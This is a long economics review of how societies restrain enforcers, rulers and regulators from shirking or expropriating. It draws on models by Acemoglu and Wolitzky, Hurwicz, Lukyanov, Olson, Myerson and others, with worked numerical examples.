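In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's formal model, enforcers can misbehave only by failing to punish a violator, not by seizing anything. After presenting their results, Acemoglu and Wolitzky briefly discuss seizure, which they call an equally important concern, and argue that including it would not complicate the analysis. As long as people can observe a seizure as easily as a failure to punish, the arrangement that gives enforcers the strongest incentive to punish also gives them the weakest incentive to seize.

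That is correct, but the strongest available incentive may still be too weak to meet the non-expropriation constraint. The enforcer in the example, who stands to lose 100, would seize 150 if he could. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model also has no link between an enforcer's ability to punish and his ability to seize other people's assets, so more effective enforcement can only help, and the trade-off that Aldashev and Zanarone found cannot appear.

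Seizure would also weaken the protection against mistakes. To deter seizure, people would have to stop cooperating when an enforcer takes something even though no producer has done wrong. One error by the enforcer, or one false report about him, could then end cooperation.

### Why an enforcer can take from one group at a time

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, all producers see the same failure and stop contributing. In practice, an enforcer's victims may be few, and other people may have gained from their loss. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, modelled the policing of citizens' rights as a coordination problem that people in different positions find hard to solve without help. An enforcer that takes from one group can keep the support of the others, which may be all the support it needs.

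A simple example shows the difficulty, though the numbers are not Weingast's. Suppose a ruler can survive resistance from either the merchants or the builders, but not from both together. A group that resists loses 1. The ruler takes 3 from the builders and gives 1 of it to the merchants. The builders would give up 1 to save 3, but they can't stop him alone. If the merchants helped, they would lose 1 by resisting and also give up the 1 they received from the ruler, and only the builders would benefit. Counting only these immediate gains and losses, the merchants side with the ruler.

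The merchants may think differently if they could be the next victims. Suppose the ruler makes such a seizure every year and is equally likely to pick either group. Each group then loses 3 half the time and gains 1 half the time, an average loss of 1 a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a pact to defend each other is worth 10 to the merchants, far more than the 2 they would lose by helping today. But if the ruler always picks the builders, the merchants gain 1 every year and have no reason to join a pact. A ruler who means to expropriate therefore does best to choose the same victims each time and let everyone else know they are safe. A regulator may have a similar advantage without trying, because if it wrongly closes one firm, that firm's competitors gain its customers.

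A government can also create such divisions. Camboni and Porcellacchia (2020) modelled a government that can tax social groups at different rates and is constrained only by their capacity for violence. It gives the stronger groups higher status and lower taxes, which makes it harder for its subjects to coordinate against it. The groups then fight one another for higher status, so the damage exceeds what the government takes.

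The groups best able to organise may also depend on the enforcer to keep them together. Ertürk (2019), in *Elite Collective Agency and the State*, described elites as having to deter the state from abusing its power while relying on it to discipline defectors in their own ranks.

People who are willing to resist still need to agree on what calls for resistance. If the merchants regard a payment as a lawful fine and the builders regard it as theft, the builders will resist alone. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) argued that ordinary people can act together to withdraw cooperation, even without a central authority to impose penalties, if they share a public standard of what is punishable. An institution has to state that standard, and people will follow it only if it is, among other things, clear, stable and open. Courts and constitutions may provide such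 a standard. Hadfield and Weingast admitted that they did not yet know how to build such a legal order where none exists.

### Whether the chain of guardians has to end

Another way to restrain an enforcer is to appoint someone to watch it. But the watcher seems to need a watcher too, and so on without end, which recalls the Roman poet Juvenal's question about who will guard the guards. Leonid Hurwicz took up this problem in his 2007 Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (published in 2008). He agreed that an endless series of dishonest guardians is logically possible, but denied that it is inevitable.

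Some rules need no human enforcer at the last step. Hurwicz's example is a device in a car park that slashes the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. He also believed there are people, whom he called intervenors, whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power or standing to discourage it in the officials below them. He thought they might be rare, but that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among them.

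Enforcement can also work when everyone is self-interested, if the guards watch one another in a circle. For example, if one guard watches a treasure, a second watches the first, and a third watches the second, the first can also watch the third, so no fourth guard is needed. Elections create the same kind of circle, since police officers guard citizens, elected supervisors guard the police, and citizens can vote the supervisors out. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Unelected higher judicial officials broke up the scheme with a sting operation, and Hurwicz thought it reasonable to believe that they acted out of ambition and to avoid blame.

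These examples show how a chain can end, but Hurwicz did not claim that it always will. His voters face Weingast's problem, because they can discipline a supervisor only if enough of them agree on what deserves dismissal. *Fundamental theory of institutions* (Myerson, 2009) reviews Hurwicz's theory of enforcement and proposes an alternative that leaves room for focal points, which are outcomes people settle on because each expects the others to.

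The hierarchy that Acemoglu and Wolitzky discuss is close to Hurwicz's third-level guardians. Each enforcer fears punishment by those one level up, and only those at the top fear that producers will stop cooperating. If a junior police officer neglects his duty, society then collapses only if every level above him fails too. *Guarding the Guardians*, by Guimaraes and Sheedy, has no higher level. In their model, several people can share power, and any group of individuals, including some of those in power, can challenge the existing arrangement, so rulers have to worry about one another.

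Guards who monitor each other may prefer to cover up each other's misconduct. Bendor, Bolte and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions across multiple games*, modelled teams whose members sometimes have a chance to cooperate usefully and sometimes harmfully. Police officers, for example, may come to a colleague's aid or keep quiet about his bribes. If an officer reports her partner, he may not back her up the next time she is in danger, so the loyalty that makes a police force effective can also help keep it corrupt.

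An organisation can try to keep the loyalty that makes officers help each other on dangerous calls, but not the loyalty that makes them hide bribery, by moving people between teams from time to time. Bendor and colleagues found that this works only if officers are more tempted to break ranks over bribes than over dangerous calls, and if dangerous calls are frequent enough, both in absolute terms and relative to opportunities for bribery. Otherwise the organisation must either tolerate some corruption or give up both kinds of loyalty. They also suggest rewarding whistleblowers, which makes silence harder to sustain. If the rewards deter collusion, they never have to be paid. Hurwicz's circle of three guards needs a similar remedy, because if all three agree to divide the treasure, nobody is left to punish them.

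### Whether people would carry out the threat

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, producers are supposed to punish an enforcer who lets a violator off by permanently ceasing to contribute. This also hurts the producers, because each loses what the others would have contributed. All of them, including the enforcer, would be better off if they agreed to forget the matter and start again. An enforcer who expects such an agreement has little reason to fear the punishment.

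Game theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if it never requires the parties to do something when they would all prefer another arrangement. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge that Jackson, Rodriguez-Barraquer and Xu objected in 2012 that equilibria in which one breach spreads until cooperation ends everywhere are not renegotiation-proof. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's own equilibrium uses this kind of collapse to punish enforcers.

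The threat still has some credibility, however, because a producer who expects everyone else to stop contributing does best to stop too. The objection holds only if producers can negotiate a fresh start together. A large, scattered population may find that as hard as organising resistance, whereas the five or six firms in a concentrated industry could probably do both.

In the worked example of the two constraints, the ruler loses 5 if cooperation ends for good. If he expects everyone to return after one period, he loses only the next period's surplus of 2, worth about 1.4 today. He would then leave the builder's pay alone only if his power was below about 0.18, and punish a dishonest merchant only if it was above about 0.86, so no level of power would satisfy both constraints.

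A long suspension could still work, but at a power of about 0.56, where the ruler's two temptations are equal, the others would have to stay away for seven periods. If each period lasts four years, that is 28 years, and merchants and builders are unlikely to hold out that long.

Several replies in the literature try to reduce the harm that punishment does to those who carry it out. Jackson and his co-authors concentrated on equilibria that limit the breakdown in cooperation after a breach. According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, Lippert and Spagnolo, and also Ali and Miller, argued for temporary exclusion or ostracism for a different reason, which is that harsher penalties discourage people from reporting what others have done. But none of these models includes specialised enforcers, so they show how a community can deal with an ordinary member who cheats, but not what it should do about someone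 whose job is to punish.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky come closer to an answer by letting enforcers punish one another. If an enforcer fails in his duty, production stops for one period while the other enforcers punish him, and then cooperation resumes. Producers are more likely to go through with a one-period stoppage than a permanent one. But this requires several enforcers who are willing to act against a colleague.

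The punishment could instead be compensation, because Aldashev and Zanarone's model allows payments from the ruler to the merchant. A ruler who had seized the builder's pay could restore the arrangement by paying the merchant up to 7 at the start of the next period, which is what the restored arrangement would then be worth to him. Discounted to the time of the seizure, a payment of 7 is the same loss of 5 as before. The merchant would not want to waive the payment, so at least one party would object to forgetting the seizure. But the ruler might refuse to pay and wait for better terms, and the result would then depend on who could wait longer.

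Hurwicz's voters have a simpler option, which is to dismiss the official and keep the office. The official loses everything the position was worth, while the public loses little and has no reason to regret carrying out the threat. This largely answers the objection for the head of an agency, who has to leave when dismissed. The threat of dismissal is much less effective against a ruler with an army, or against an agency whose next head would have the same powers and face the same temptations.

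### Enforcement without a threat against the enforcer

Some enforcement may emerge even if nobody can punish the strongest party. *The Emergence of Enforcement* (Anderlini, Felli and Piccione, 2024) models agents who have no agreements to rely on and can take from anyone weaker. The model covers two periods, so the prospect of future dealings plays no part. Before any seizures take place, each agent chooses either to cooperate, which increases his wealth but leaves him unable to seize, or to keep the power to seize from those below him.

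In one example, two agents have 100 each and would have 110 each if they cooperated. They don't, because the stronger one prefers to take 80 from the weaker. Then a third agent arrives who is stronger than both. If they cooperate, he takes 40 from each and leaves them with 70 each. If the middle agent instead took 80 from the weakest, the strongest would take 120 from the middle agent alone. That would leave the middle agent with 60, minus whatever taking the 80 had cost him, so he cooperates.

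Anderlini and colleagues assume that it is easier to take from someone who has already accumulated stolen wealth, so the top agent turns on him. That assumption suits goods that people can store, such as grain. Anderlini and colleagues recognise that a successful thief might spend his gains on defence, but they leave this out because they consider elaborate defences part of a later stage of society.

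Under these assumptions, cooperation is possible in any sufficiently large group with one agent above all the rest, whatever the ranking below him. The total that the top agent takes does not grow with the size of the group, so each cooperating member of a large group may lose very little, while anyone who starts seizing from others loses the full amount to him. The same model also allows much worse outcomes. If many agents stand directly below the top one and each has someone weaker to rob, they may all do so at once. The top agent then takes so little from each of them that none has a reason to stop.

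The weakest agent in the three-person example is better off with the enforcer, since he keeps 70 instead of 20. But cooperation adds only 20 to the pair's wealth and the enforcer takes 80, so the pair's total falls from 200 to 140. Nobody punishes the enforcer for this. He stops at 80 only because each further unit is harder to seize, and he would take more if seizing became easier.

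## What must be observed for the bargain to hold

People can punish an enforcer for breaking a promise only if they know he has broken it. Aldashev and Zanarone assume they always know. In their model, only the merchant's failure to pay the builder can stay hidden, and the ruler learns of it with probability q.

The ruler can't exploit even this gap. The judge who verifies the builder's complaint announces it publicly, so everyone knows what the ruler knows. The ruler can't ignore a breach and claim he never heard of it, or punish the merchant for a breach that didn't happen. Many regulators investigate cases themselves, often in private, so outsiders may be unable to rule out either abuse.

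### When nobody can tell whether the enforcer is working

Suppose the judge reports breaches to the ruler privately. If nothing happens to the merchant, the builder can't tell whether the ruler ignored the report or never received one. Let s be the chance that the others find out when the ruler ignores a breach he knows about. Shirking then costs him only s times his continuation value, and the simplified enforcement constraint becomes

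kC/q ≤ s(V − C)/r

The non-expropriation constraint doesn't change. In the worked example, the arrangement was worth 5 to the ruler, he heard of 80 per cent of breaches (q), and he needed a power of at least 0.5 to be willing to punish. If the others discover only three-quarters of his failures to punish (s), he needs 0.625, which is also the most power he can safely have. A fall in q from 80 to 60 per cent had the same effect, because only the product of q and s matters.

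Counting the violators an enforcer catches doesn't solve this problem. In *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, Buechel and Muehlheusser (2014) modelled an authority that sees only how many offenders an inspector detects. In a simple case, people's gains from an offence are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the fine is 1. If the inspector catches 20 per cent of offenders, 80 per cent of people offend, so he detects 16 per cent of the population. He detects the same share if he catches 80 per cent of offenders, because only 20 per cent of people then offend.

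An inspector who dislikes effort and doesn't mind crime will choose lax monitoring over strict monitoring, since both earn the same reward. Buechel and Muehlheusser show that in this case no reward based on detections can make him catch more than half of offenders, so at least half the population offends. Doubling the fine deters more people at any given level of monitoring, but detections then peak when the inspector catches only a quarter of offenders, and half the population still offends. An inspector who cares enough about reducing crime will choose strict monitoring, but the authority can't tell from the number of detections which kind of inspector it has.

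Firms know more than the authority about how often inspectors visit them, and they can learn from visits that don't happen. Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, studied a firm that is unsure whether its inspector can do his job. A "constrained" inspector audits at a low fixed rate. A "functioning" inspector can make an audit more likely by working harder, but can't guarantee one. An audit may miss a violation, and if it finds one the relationship ends. The inspector is also unsure whether the firm is committed to complying or complies only when that is in its interest.

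In Lukyanov's numerical example, a constrained inspector audits in 2 per cent of periods. A functioning inspector audits in 20 per cent of periods with low effort and 80 per cent with high effort. The firm initially thinks the two types are equally likely. If it assumes that a functioning inspector works hard, it expects an audit with probability 0.41. A firm that cared only about the current period would violate if it thought the probability of an audit was below about 0.22. After one period without an audit, the firm should put the chance that its inspector is constrained at 83 per cent. It then expects an audit with probability 0.15, and violates.

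Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap. A functioning inspector already works as hard as possible, because violations are likely and worth finding, but the firm still expects too little enforcement to make compliance worthwhile. The firm already assumes that a functioning inspector is doing his best, so more effort can't deter it.

Patient firms are harder to discourage from complying, because being caught would cost them more future income. Lukyanov proves that a long enough run of missed audits still leads to the trap, provided that a constrained inspector audits less often than a functioning one, even a lazy one, and that the inspector isn't too confident of the firm's honesty. In the example, the run that guarantees this is 61 periods if the players value next period's income at half of today's, and 575 if they value it at 90 per cent. These lengths suffice in any equilibrium, but the trap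 may begin much sooner.

In the ruler and merchant example, the capacity trap changes the merchant's belief about q. If he comes to believe that the ruler hears of 40 per cent of breaches instead of 80, the punishment needed to deter him doubles from 10 to 20, and so does the ruler's cost of carrying it out. The enforcement constraint tightens even though the ruler is as well informed as before.

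An audit that finds nothing can end the trap, because it shows that the inspector can still audit. A regulator that publishes only its penalties omits this evidence, so its record looks the same whether it audited a hundred firms and found nothing or audited none. Lukyanov also found that reducing the gap between good and bad inspectors makes missed audits less damaging. Suppose a reform raises the constrained rate from 2 to 12 per cent and lowers the best functioning rate from 80 to 70 per cent. The firm still expects an audit with probability 0.41 at first, but after one missed audit it expects the next with probability 0.27 instead of 0.15. A probability of 0.27 is still enough to deter a firm that cares only about the current period.

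Clean audits are less reassuring when firms know in advance which of their activities an inspector might check. Ablyatifov and Lukyanov (2026), in *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending*, modelled an administrator who repeatedly funds an agency's public projects. The agency sees whether an audit programme is in place before it decides whether to carry out the project or keep the money. Once the administrator trusts an agency enough, it audits only some projects. A dishonest agency then carries out the projects covered by the programme and steals the money for the others, so it can keep getting clean findings indefinitely.

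A fixed timetable makes an idle inspector easier to spot. *Relational Enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) studies a regulator who wants a firm to comply and to report its own breaches, but can check only through costly inspections. In the equilibria that are best for the regulator, inspections follow a regular cycle. When the firm reports a breach, the regulator suspends inspections and fines the firm until it complies again. The paper also shows that the regulator would do better with random inspections if it could commit to them.

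Random inspections give a lazy inspector an excuse for not visiting. If a firm has a one-in-four chance of being due a visit each month, it has about a 3 per cent chance of seeing nobody for a year even if the inspector does his job. Under a timetable, a single missed date shows that he hasn't done it. But a timetable lets the firm prepare. That matters less for a sprinkler system, which takes time to install and stays in place, than for a fire exit that the owner can unlock on the morning of the visit.

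More frequent inspection may also weaken a firm's reasons to comply. *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) models a regulator that continually decides whether to give a firm resources, and the firm's private efforts determine whether it remains eligible. Part of the reward for passing an inspection is a period of trust afterwards. Ablyatifov and Lukyanov explain that more frequent inspections shorten these periods and can remove the firm's incentive to invest in staying eligible.

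Achim and Knoepfle found that when trust is low, effort and oversight reinforce each other, which may leave the two sides with a coordination problem. For example, a firm may see no point in improving if it expects no inspector to confirm it, and the regulator may see no point in inspecting if it expects no improvement. An outsider who saw neither inspections nor progress would have trouble telling which side was to blame.

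### When expropriation looks like enforcement

An enforcer can take from people without openly seizing anything. He can fine a firm for a violation he invented, which is false accusation, or demand payment for not accusing it, which is extortion. He can also punish real violations only at firms he has singled out for unrelated reasons. In each case, the victim may know what happened while everyone else sees either ordinary enforcement or nothing.

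To see how disguise affects the worked example, let the merchant and the builder stand for many merchants and builders, who stop cooperating only if they recognise a seizure for what it is. If they do so with probability m, the ruler's expected loss from seizing is m times his continuation value, and the simplified non-expropriation constraint becomes

ψC ≤ m(V − C)/r

A ruler with a power of 0.6 could gain 4.8 by seizing a bonus. He holds back if everyone would recognise the seizure, because he would lose an arrangement worth 5 to him. If people recognise only nine seizures in ten, his expected loss falls to 4.5, and he seizes the bonus. If they recognise eight in ten, he holds back only if his power is at most 0.5, and he needs at least 0.5 to be willing to punish. If they recognise fewer than eight in ten, no level of power meets both conditions while the arrangement is worth 5. If they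 recognise only half, it would have to be worth 8 to stop a ruler with a power of 0.5 from seizing.

Hidden shirking and disguised expropriation narrow the workable range from opposite ends. If people miss a tenth of the ruler's failures to punish and a tenth of his seizures, the range shrinks from 0.5–0.625 to about 0.55–0.56.

Treating every suspicious fine as a seizure doesn't solve the problem, because an honest ruler who may lose people's cooperation anyway has less reason to stay honest. Suppose people recognise 80 per cent of seizures but also wrongly end cooperation with an honest ruler in 5 per cent of periods. The arrangement is then worth only about 4.4 to him. Seizing raises his chance of losing it from 5 to 80 per cent, so his expected loss from seizing is about 3.3, compared with 4 if people made no false accusations.

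False accusations also weaken deterrence, even if the enforcer catches as many real violators as before. The firm in the earlier example gains 10 by leaving out a safety measure and faces an even chance of a fine of 20. If the inspector also fines one in five compliant firms, a violator expects to pay 10 and a compliant firm expects to pay 4. Complying then saves the firm only 6 in expected fines, less than the 10 it gains by leaving out the safety measure, so it leaves the measure out. The fine would have to rise to more than 33 to deter it, and each false accusation would then do more harm.

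Whether the enforcer wants to accuse innocent people depends on what he gains from punishing them. The ruler with a power of 0.4 combined punishment with extra tax to deter the merchant. To accuse an honest merchant convincingly, he would have to spend 4.95 on the punishment, more than the 1.75 he would collect in tax. If he could instead impose a fine of 10 at no cost and keep it, every invented breach would earn him 10. Fines make honest enforcement cheaper than imprisonment does, but they make false accusation more profitable when the enforcer keeps the proceeds.

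Aldashev and Zanarone point out that a ruler who always heard the builder could punish the merchant after any complaint, without waiting for a judge to verify it. This would no longer be safe if the builder received compensation, because he could then profit from a false complaint.

Extortion is harder to find in the records than false accusation, because a firm that pays an inspector not to invent a violation ends up with a clean report. Outsiders may take that report as good news about both the firm and the inspector, as they would a clean audit in Lukyanov's model. A high number of detections is no better evidence. The inspector in Buechel and Muehlheusser's model can report only real offenders, but if he could also frame people, some of the 16 per cent he detected might be innocent.

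A careful review of every case a regulator brings can still miss selective enforcement. Suppose 40 firms have broken a rule and the regulator fines only the ten that have criticised it in public. Every fine is correct, but the odds against picking exactly those ten by chance are more than 800 million to one. An outsider who doesn't know about the other 30 violators can't tell that the regulator fined only its critics. The allegation against Maria Vullo was of this kind. The New York regulator was accused of offering to overlook Lloyd's other infractions if it stopped insuring gun groups. To test such an allegation, a court needs to know which cases the regulator dropped as well as which it pursued.

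### When people see different things

Even misconduct that somebody notices may do the enforcer little harm if news of it spreads slowly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky extended their model to large groups in which people meet at random and may see little beyond their own dealings. When an enforcer lets a violator off, the people who saw it stop contributing, and others learn of it only through later meetings. This news spreads more slowly than news of an ordinary violation would in a community without enforcers, because a witness has to see both that someone failed to contribute and that the enforcer didn't punish them.

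The delay reduces how much the enforcer is willing to spend on punishment. In the earlier example with five producers, he would spend up to 100. If only one producer stops contributing in the first year after he shirks, and one more stops in each later year, his loss is worth only about 67 today. Acemoglu and Wolitzky still found that a community with enforcers can sustain more cooperation than one that relies only on the spread of bad news, if punishment is effective enough or people are patient enough.

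Acemoglu and Wolitzky also studied a case in which people see what their current partners did in their most recent dealings. This can support as much cooperation as if everyone saw the whole history, because an enforcer who lets a violator off starts to suffer for it at his next meeting. This suggests that the next firm a regulator deals with should receive a reliable account of the regulator's last case, even if the wider public never reads it.

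What enforcers know also matters. If they see everything and punishment is effective, it is still best for them to punish a violator once and for everyone to then resume cooperation. But Acemoglu and Wolitzky constructed an example with four producers and two enforcers in which the producers know more than the enforcers, and several rounds of punishment may support more cooperation. Withdrawing cooperation can't make an enforcer less willing to punish if he doesn't know it will happen.

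These results concern enforcers who fail to punish. When an enforcer seizes assets, the victim is usually the first to know, but its business may be only a small part of what the enforcer stands to lose. Suppose a regulator oversees 20 firms, each worth 50 to it, and can seize 300 from one of them. If only the victim leaves, the regulator gains 250 overall. If the other 19 learn of the seizure and leave with probability m, the regulator expects to lose 50 + 950m, which exceeds the 300 it seized only if m is more than about 0.26. The victim therefore has to convince the other firms, which may have reason to doubt a company that has just paid a fine.

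The bargain is harder still to sustain if people have to act together. Suppose the ruler suffers no loss unless the merchants and the builders both withdraw, and each group independently recognises 90 per cent of seizures. Only 81 per cent of seizures will be recognised by both groups, which is barely enough to deter a ruler with a power of 0.5 in the worked example. If each group recognises 85 per cent, both will recognise the same seizure about 72 per cent of the time, and he will seize.

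Even this calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that each group acts whenever it recognises a seizure. Merchants who are sure of a seizure may still do nothing if they doubt that the builders have noticed. Private messages may not remove that doubt, since each group may wonder whether the other received and believed them. If a body that both groups trust publishes a finding, each group learns what happened and that the other knows it too. In Aldashev and Zanarone's model, a judge publicly announces the merchant's breaches, but nobody has to announce the ruler's, because the model assumes everyone sees them.

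### Transparency about firms and about the enforcer

Information about firms' conduct raises q, while information about the enforcer's conduct raises s and m, and neither can replace the other. If a ruler has a power of 0.55 and people recognise 80 per cent of his seizures, he will seize a bonus, because he would gain 4.4 and expects to lose only 4. If the courts improve until he hears of every breach, he loses 3.6 instead of 4.5 when he punishes a dishonest merchant, but he was already willing to punish, and he still seizes the bonus. If people instead learn to recognise 90 per cent of seizures, his expected loss rises to 4.5 and he doesn't seize it. A ruler with a power of 0.45 doesn't punish, because he would lose too much by it. Even if everyone can see all he does, he won't punish until he hears of more breaches.

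Making firms more transparent to the regulator can even increase the danger of expropriation. A regulator that knows of every minor violation can find a genuine charge against almost any firm it wants to pressure, and outsiders will find it harder to tell that the charge is a pretext. In the simplified constraints, m would then fall as q rose, which is another possible explanation for Aldashev and Zanarone's 2017 result on faster courts.

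Transparency about the enforcer also has a drawback if the enforcer is weak. In Lukyanov's example, the firm's initial uncertainty about its inspector is enough to deter it for one period even if he is constrained. Suppose ten firms share an inspector who has the same chance of auditing each, and they compare notes. If none has been audited after a single period, they can be almost certain that he is constrained, and all ten may start to violate. Such comparisons pose little risk to a functioning inspector who works hard, because the chance that he would miss all ten firms is about one in ten million.

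A weak regulator may deter more violations for a while by keeping its inspections secret. But secrecy also makes it harder to notice when the regulator drops a case for a friend or invents one against a critic.

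## Arrangements that make a promise not to expropriate credible

People may see everything an enforcer does and still have reason to fear it. In the worked example, a ruler with a power of 0.7 could gain 5.6 by seizing the builder's pay, while all future cooperation is worth only 5 to him, so he would seize the pay even in full view. The builder will work only if something raises the value of the ruler's future or reduces what the ruler can take today. The merchant will pay only if the ruler is still willing and able to punish him for not paying.

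### A long horizon and a stake in output

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson explained a ruler's restraint by comparing two kinds of bandit. Roving bandits take everything they find, so people stop producing and soon there is little left to steal. A stationary bandit settles in one place, keeps other bandits out and collects a regular tax. He has what Olson called an "encompassing interest" in his territory because he will also tax what it produces next year.

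Suppose a territory produces 100 when there is no tax, and output falls by 1 for every percentage point of tax. A stationary bandit collects the most revenue, 25, by taxing at 50 per cent. At that rate he will pay 10 for a road that raises output by 30, since he receives 15 of the increase. If the road cost 20, he wouldn't build it, even though the territory as a whole would gain.

Rulers have reason to tax less when they earn part of the territory's income themselves. A ruling group that earns 40 per cent of all income and keeps all the tax does best with a rate of about 17 per cent, because a higher tax would destroy some of its own output. Olson and Martin McGuire worked out this kind of comparison in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996). In Olson's theory, as Dourado summarises it in *An Olsonian puzzle*, secure autocrats tax less than insecure ones, and self-interested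 majorities tax less still.

A longer horizon raises the continuation value, which relaxes both the enforcement constraint and the non-expropriation constraint. A stake in output gives the regulator less reason to ruin a safe business, but also less reason to close a dangerous one. If it receives a tenth of the revenue of the malls it inspects, closing a mall that takes in 500 a year costs it 50 a year, whether the mall is safe or dangerous. Fines avoid this problem as long as they leave the violator in business.

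Restraint of this kind disappears when the ruler expects to leave soon. According to Olson, such a ruler gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it would yield before he leaves. If a field is worth 100 and yields 8 a year in tax, taxing it takes more than 12 years to bring in as much as confiscating it. A ruler who expects five more years in office would collect 40 by taxing the field and 100 by confiscating it.

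A secure ruler may not care mainly about revenue. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen suggested that Stalin and Mao may have been maximising personal power. A ruler with much to lose may also resist liberalisation more fiercely, for fear that a richer and freer society will overthrow him. This matters for the non-expropriation constraint because the ruler's continuation value protects the builder only if it depends on the builder's work. A ruler who wants above all to stay in power may be safer when builders are poor.

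### Legal limits on what an enforcer can take

A law can reduce what a ruler gains by expropriating, instead of raising the value of the future he would lose. If a law that he can't break stops him from taking more than 60 per cent of anyone's income, the ruler with a power of 0.7 can gain only 4.8 by seizing the builder's pay, less than the 5 he would lose. A duty to pay compensation works similarly. If he had to return a fifth of whatever he took, he would gain about 4.5.

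Neither limit makes this ruler less willing to punish, because he punishes the merchant by means other than tax. The ruler with a power of 0.4, by contrast, was willing to punish only because he could raise a dishonest merchant's tax from 22.5 to 40 per cent, which replaced part of a more expensive punishment. If the law fixed the tax at 22.5 per cent whatever the merchant did, punishing would cost the ruler 6 and he would refuse. The same kind of law can therefore make a strong ruler trustworthy but leave a weaker one unwilling to punish dishonest merchants.

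Ceilings on fines raise the same difficulty. If a firm gains 10 by leaving out a safety measure and has an even chance of being caught, it takes a fine of at least 20 to deter it. A ceiling of 15 reduces the expected fine to 7.5, so the firm leaves the measure out. The regulator can make up for the lower ceiling by catching two violators in three. But a firm that gains 100 from the same violation would still be 85 ahead after paying a fine of 15, even if the regulator caught it every time. Legislators can instead tie the ceiling to a firm's turnover, as the EU's AI Act does. This lets the regulator threaten large firms with larger fines, but it also lets the regulator take more from them.

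A ceiling on each fine doesn't limit the number of fines. An agency that kept the money could fine 60 compliant firms 20 each and collect 1,200, which is more than a continuation value of 1,000. Sending the proceeds to the treasury removes the agency's motive to do this, but not the treasury's.

Under a compensation rule, someone has to decide what counts as a taking. If a court ordered compensation for every business an official closed, closing a dangerous mall would cost as much as closing a safe one. If the court exempted anything an official called a punishment, he could take a safe mall by accusing its owner of a violation.

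### Courts and administrators who can refuse

A ruler can ignore a legal limit if everyone around him keeps obeying him. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, showed how a ruler's own supporters can prevent this by meeting with one another. In the model, a ruler collects the income of an island and has to fight challengers who arrive at random. He needs captains, who will fight for him only if they trust him to pay them after he wins.

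If the ruler pays his captains a total of W out of an income of R, future income is discounted at rate δ, challengers arrive at an average rate of λ a year and he wins each battle with probability p, his position is worth

(R − W)/(δ + λ(1 − p))

Suppose R is 100, δ is 5 per cent and a challenger comes on average every five years. The ruler and each challenger have ten captains, so the ruler wins half his battles. If he pays each captain 3.8 a year, he keeps 62 a year, and his position is worth 62/0.15, or about 413.

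Myerson calls a ruler absolute if he deals with each captain separately, so that a captain he cheats withdraws alone and the rest don't find out. Such a ruler could stop paying two of the ten. With moderately increasing returns to the size of an army, this lowers his chance of winning to about 42 per cent, but the money he saves more than makes up for it. His position is then worth about 418, so captains who understand this won't trust a promise to pay all ten.

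Now suppose the captains gather at court, where a cheated captain can complain or the others can notice his absence. If they all withdraw whenever the ruler cheats one of them, a ruler who cheats keeps the whole 100 a year only until the next challenger defeats him. That income is worth 400, and he now does better by paying all ten captains. The ruler gains from this arrangement too, because an absolute ruler cannot recruit as many captains as he would like.

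The captains' court protects captains. In Myerson's account, the essential contract is between a leader and his active supporters, not the general population. The builder is safe only if the captains treat an attack on him as a breach of the ruler's duty to them. If the ruler shares the builder's money with them, they have reason to encourage the seizure.

Officials who never choose policy can also limit what a ruler does, because he needs them to carry out his orders. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, modelled a ruler who chooses a legal or an illegal policy and administrators who each decide how hard to work on it. Even administrators who don't object to the illegal policy may hold back, because if the ruler falls, a new government may prosecute or dismiss those who worked hardest on it. The ruler may then choose a legal policy he likes less,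 because his officials will put more effort into it.

What each official does depends on what he expects of the others. Suppose an official gains 5 by carrying out an illegal order energetically, but has an even chance of a penalty of 40 if the ruler falls. When his colleagues obey, the ruler has only a 10 per cent chance of falling. The expected penalty is then 2, so the official obeys too. When they drag their feet, the ruler's chance of falling rises to 50 per cent and the expected penalty to 10, so the official also drags his feet. The penalty itself is the same in both cases. Dragu and Polborn conclude that a widely known law can restrain a ruler partly by helping officials predict what their colleagues will do.

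The threat is weaker when punishment comes late. Greece prosecuted members of its military and police within two years of its return to democracy in 1974, whereas courts in Chile and Argentina began convicting hundreds of officials more than 20 years after military rule ended. An official who discounts the future at 10 per cent a year gives a penalty 20 years away about 15 per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

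In Dragu and Polborn's model, officials face no penalty for carrying out a legal policy, so the threat of being penalized doesn't make honest enforcement harder. Real officials may be unsure what a later court will consider legal, so they may hesitate to close an unsafe building as well as to seize a safe one. Appeals similarly discourage honest enforcement. If legal challenges raise the cost of punishment by a quarter, a ruler with a power of 0.55 stops punishing dishonest merchants, because the cost of punishing one rises from 4.5 to about 5.6.

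Judges can rule against a government only if it can't easily punish them or reverse their decisions. Spiller and Tommasi (2004), in *The Institutions of Regulation*, argue that courts have more freedom when different parties control the executive and the legislature. They add that some judicial review can develop even where one party controls both. They cite research showing that Argentina's Supreme Court was much more likely to overturn a provincial government's decisions than the central government's. A court like that protects people from an enforcer only while the enforcer is weaker than the others the court answers to.

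### Exit and competition between jurisdictions

People who can't restrain an enforcer may be able to leave. If the builder can move some of his pay abroad in time, so that a ruler with a power of 0.7 can reach only 60 per cent of it, the ruler would gain only 4.8 by seizing the pay and so leaves it alone. Competing jurisdictions make leaving easier, since another ruler may welcome the builder and the tax he would pay.

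But merchants can leave too. If half of all dishonest merchants escape before the ruler can punish them, the punishment for those he catches has to double, from 10 to 20. Each punishment would then cost the same ruler 6 instead of 3, so he would refuse to carry it out. Exit therefore relaxes the non-expropriation constraint but tightens the enforcement constraint.

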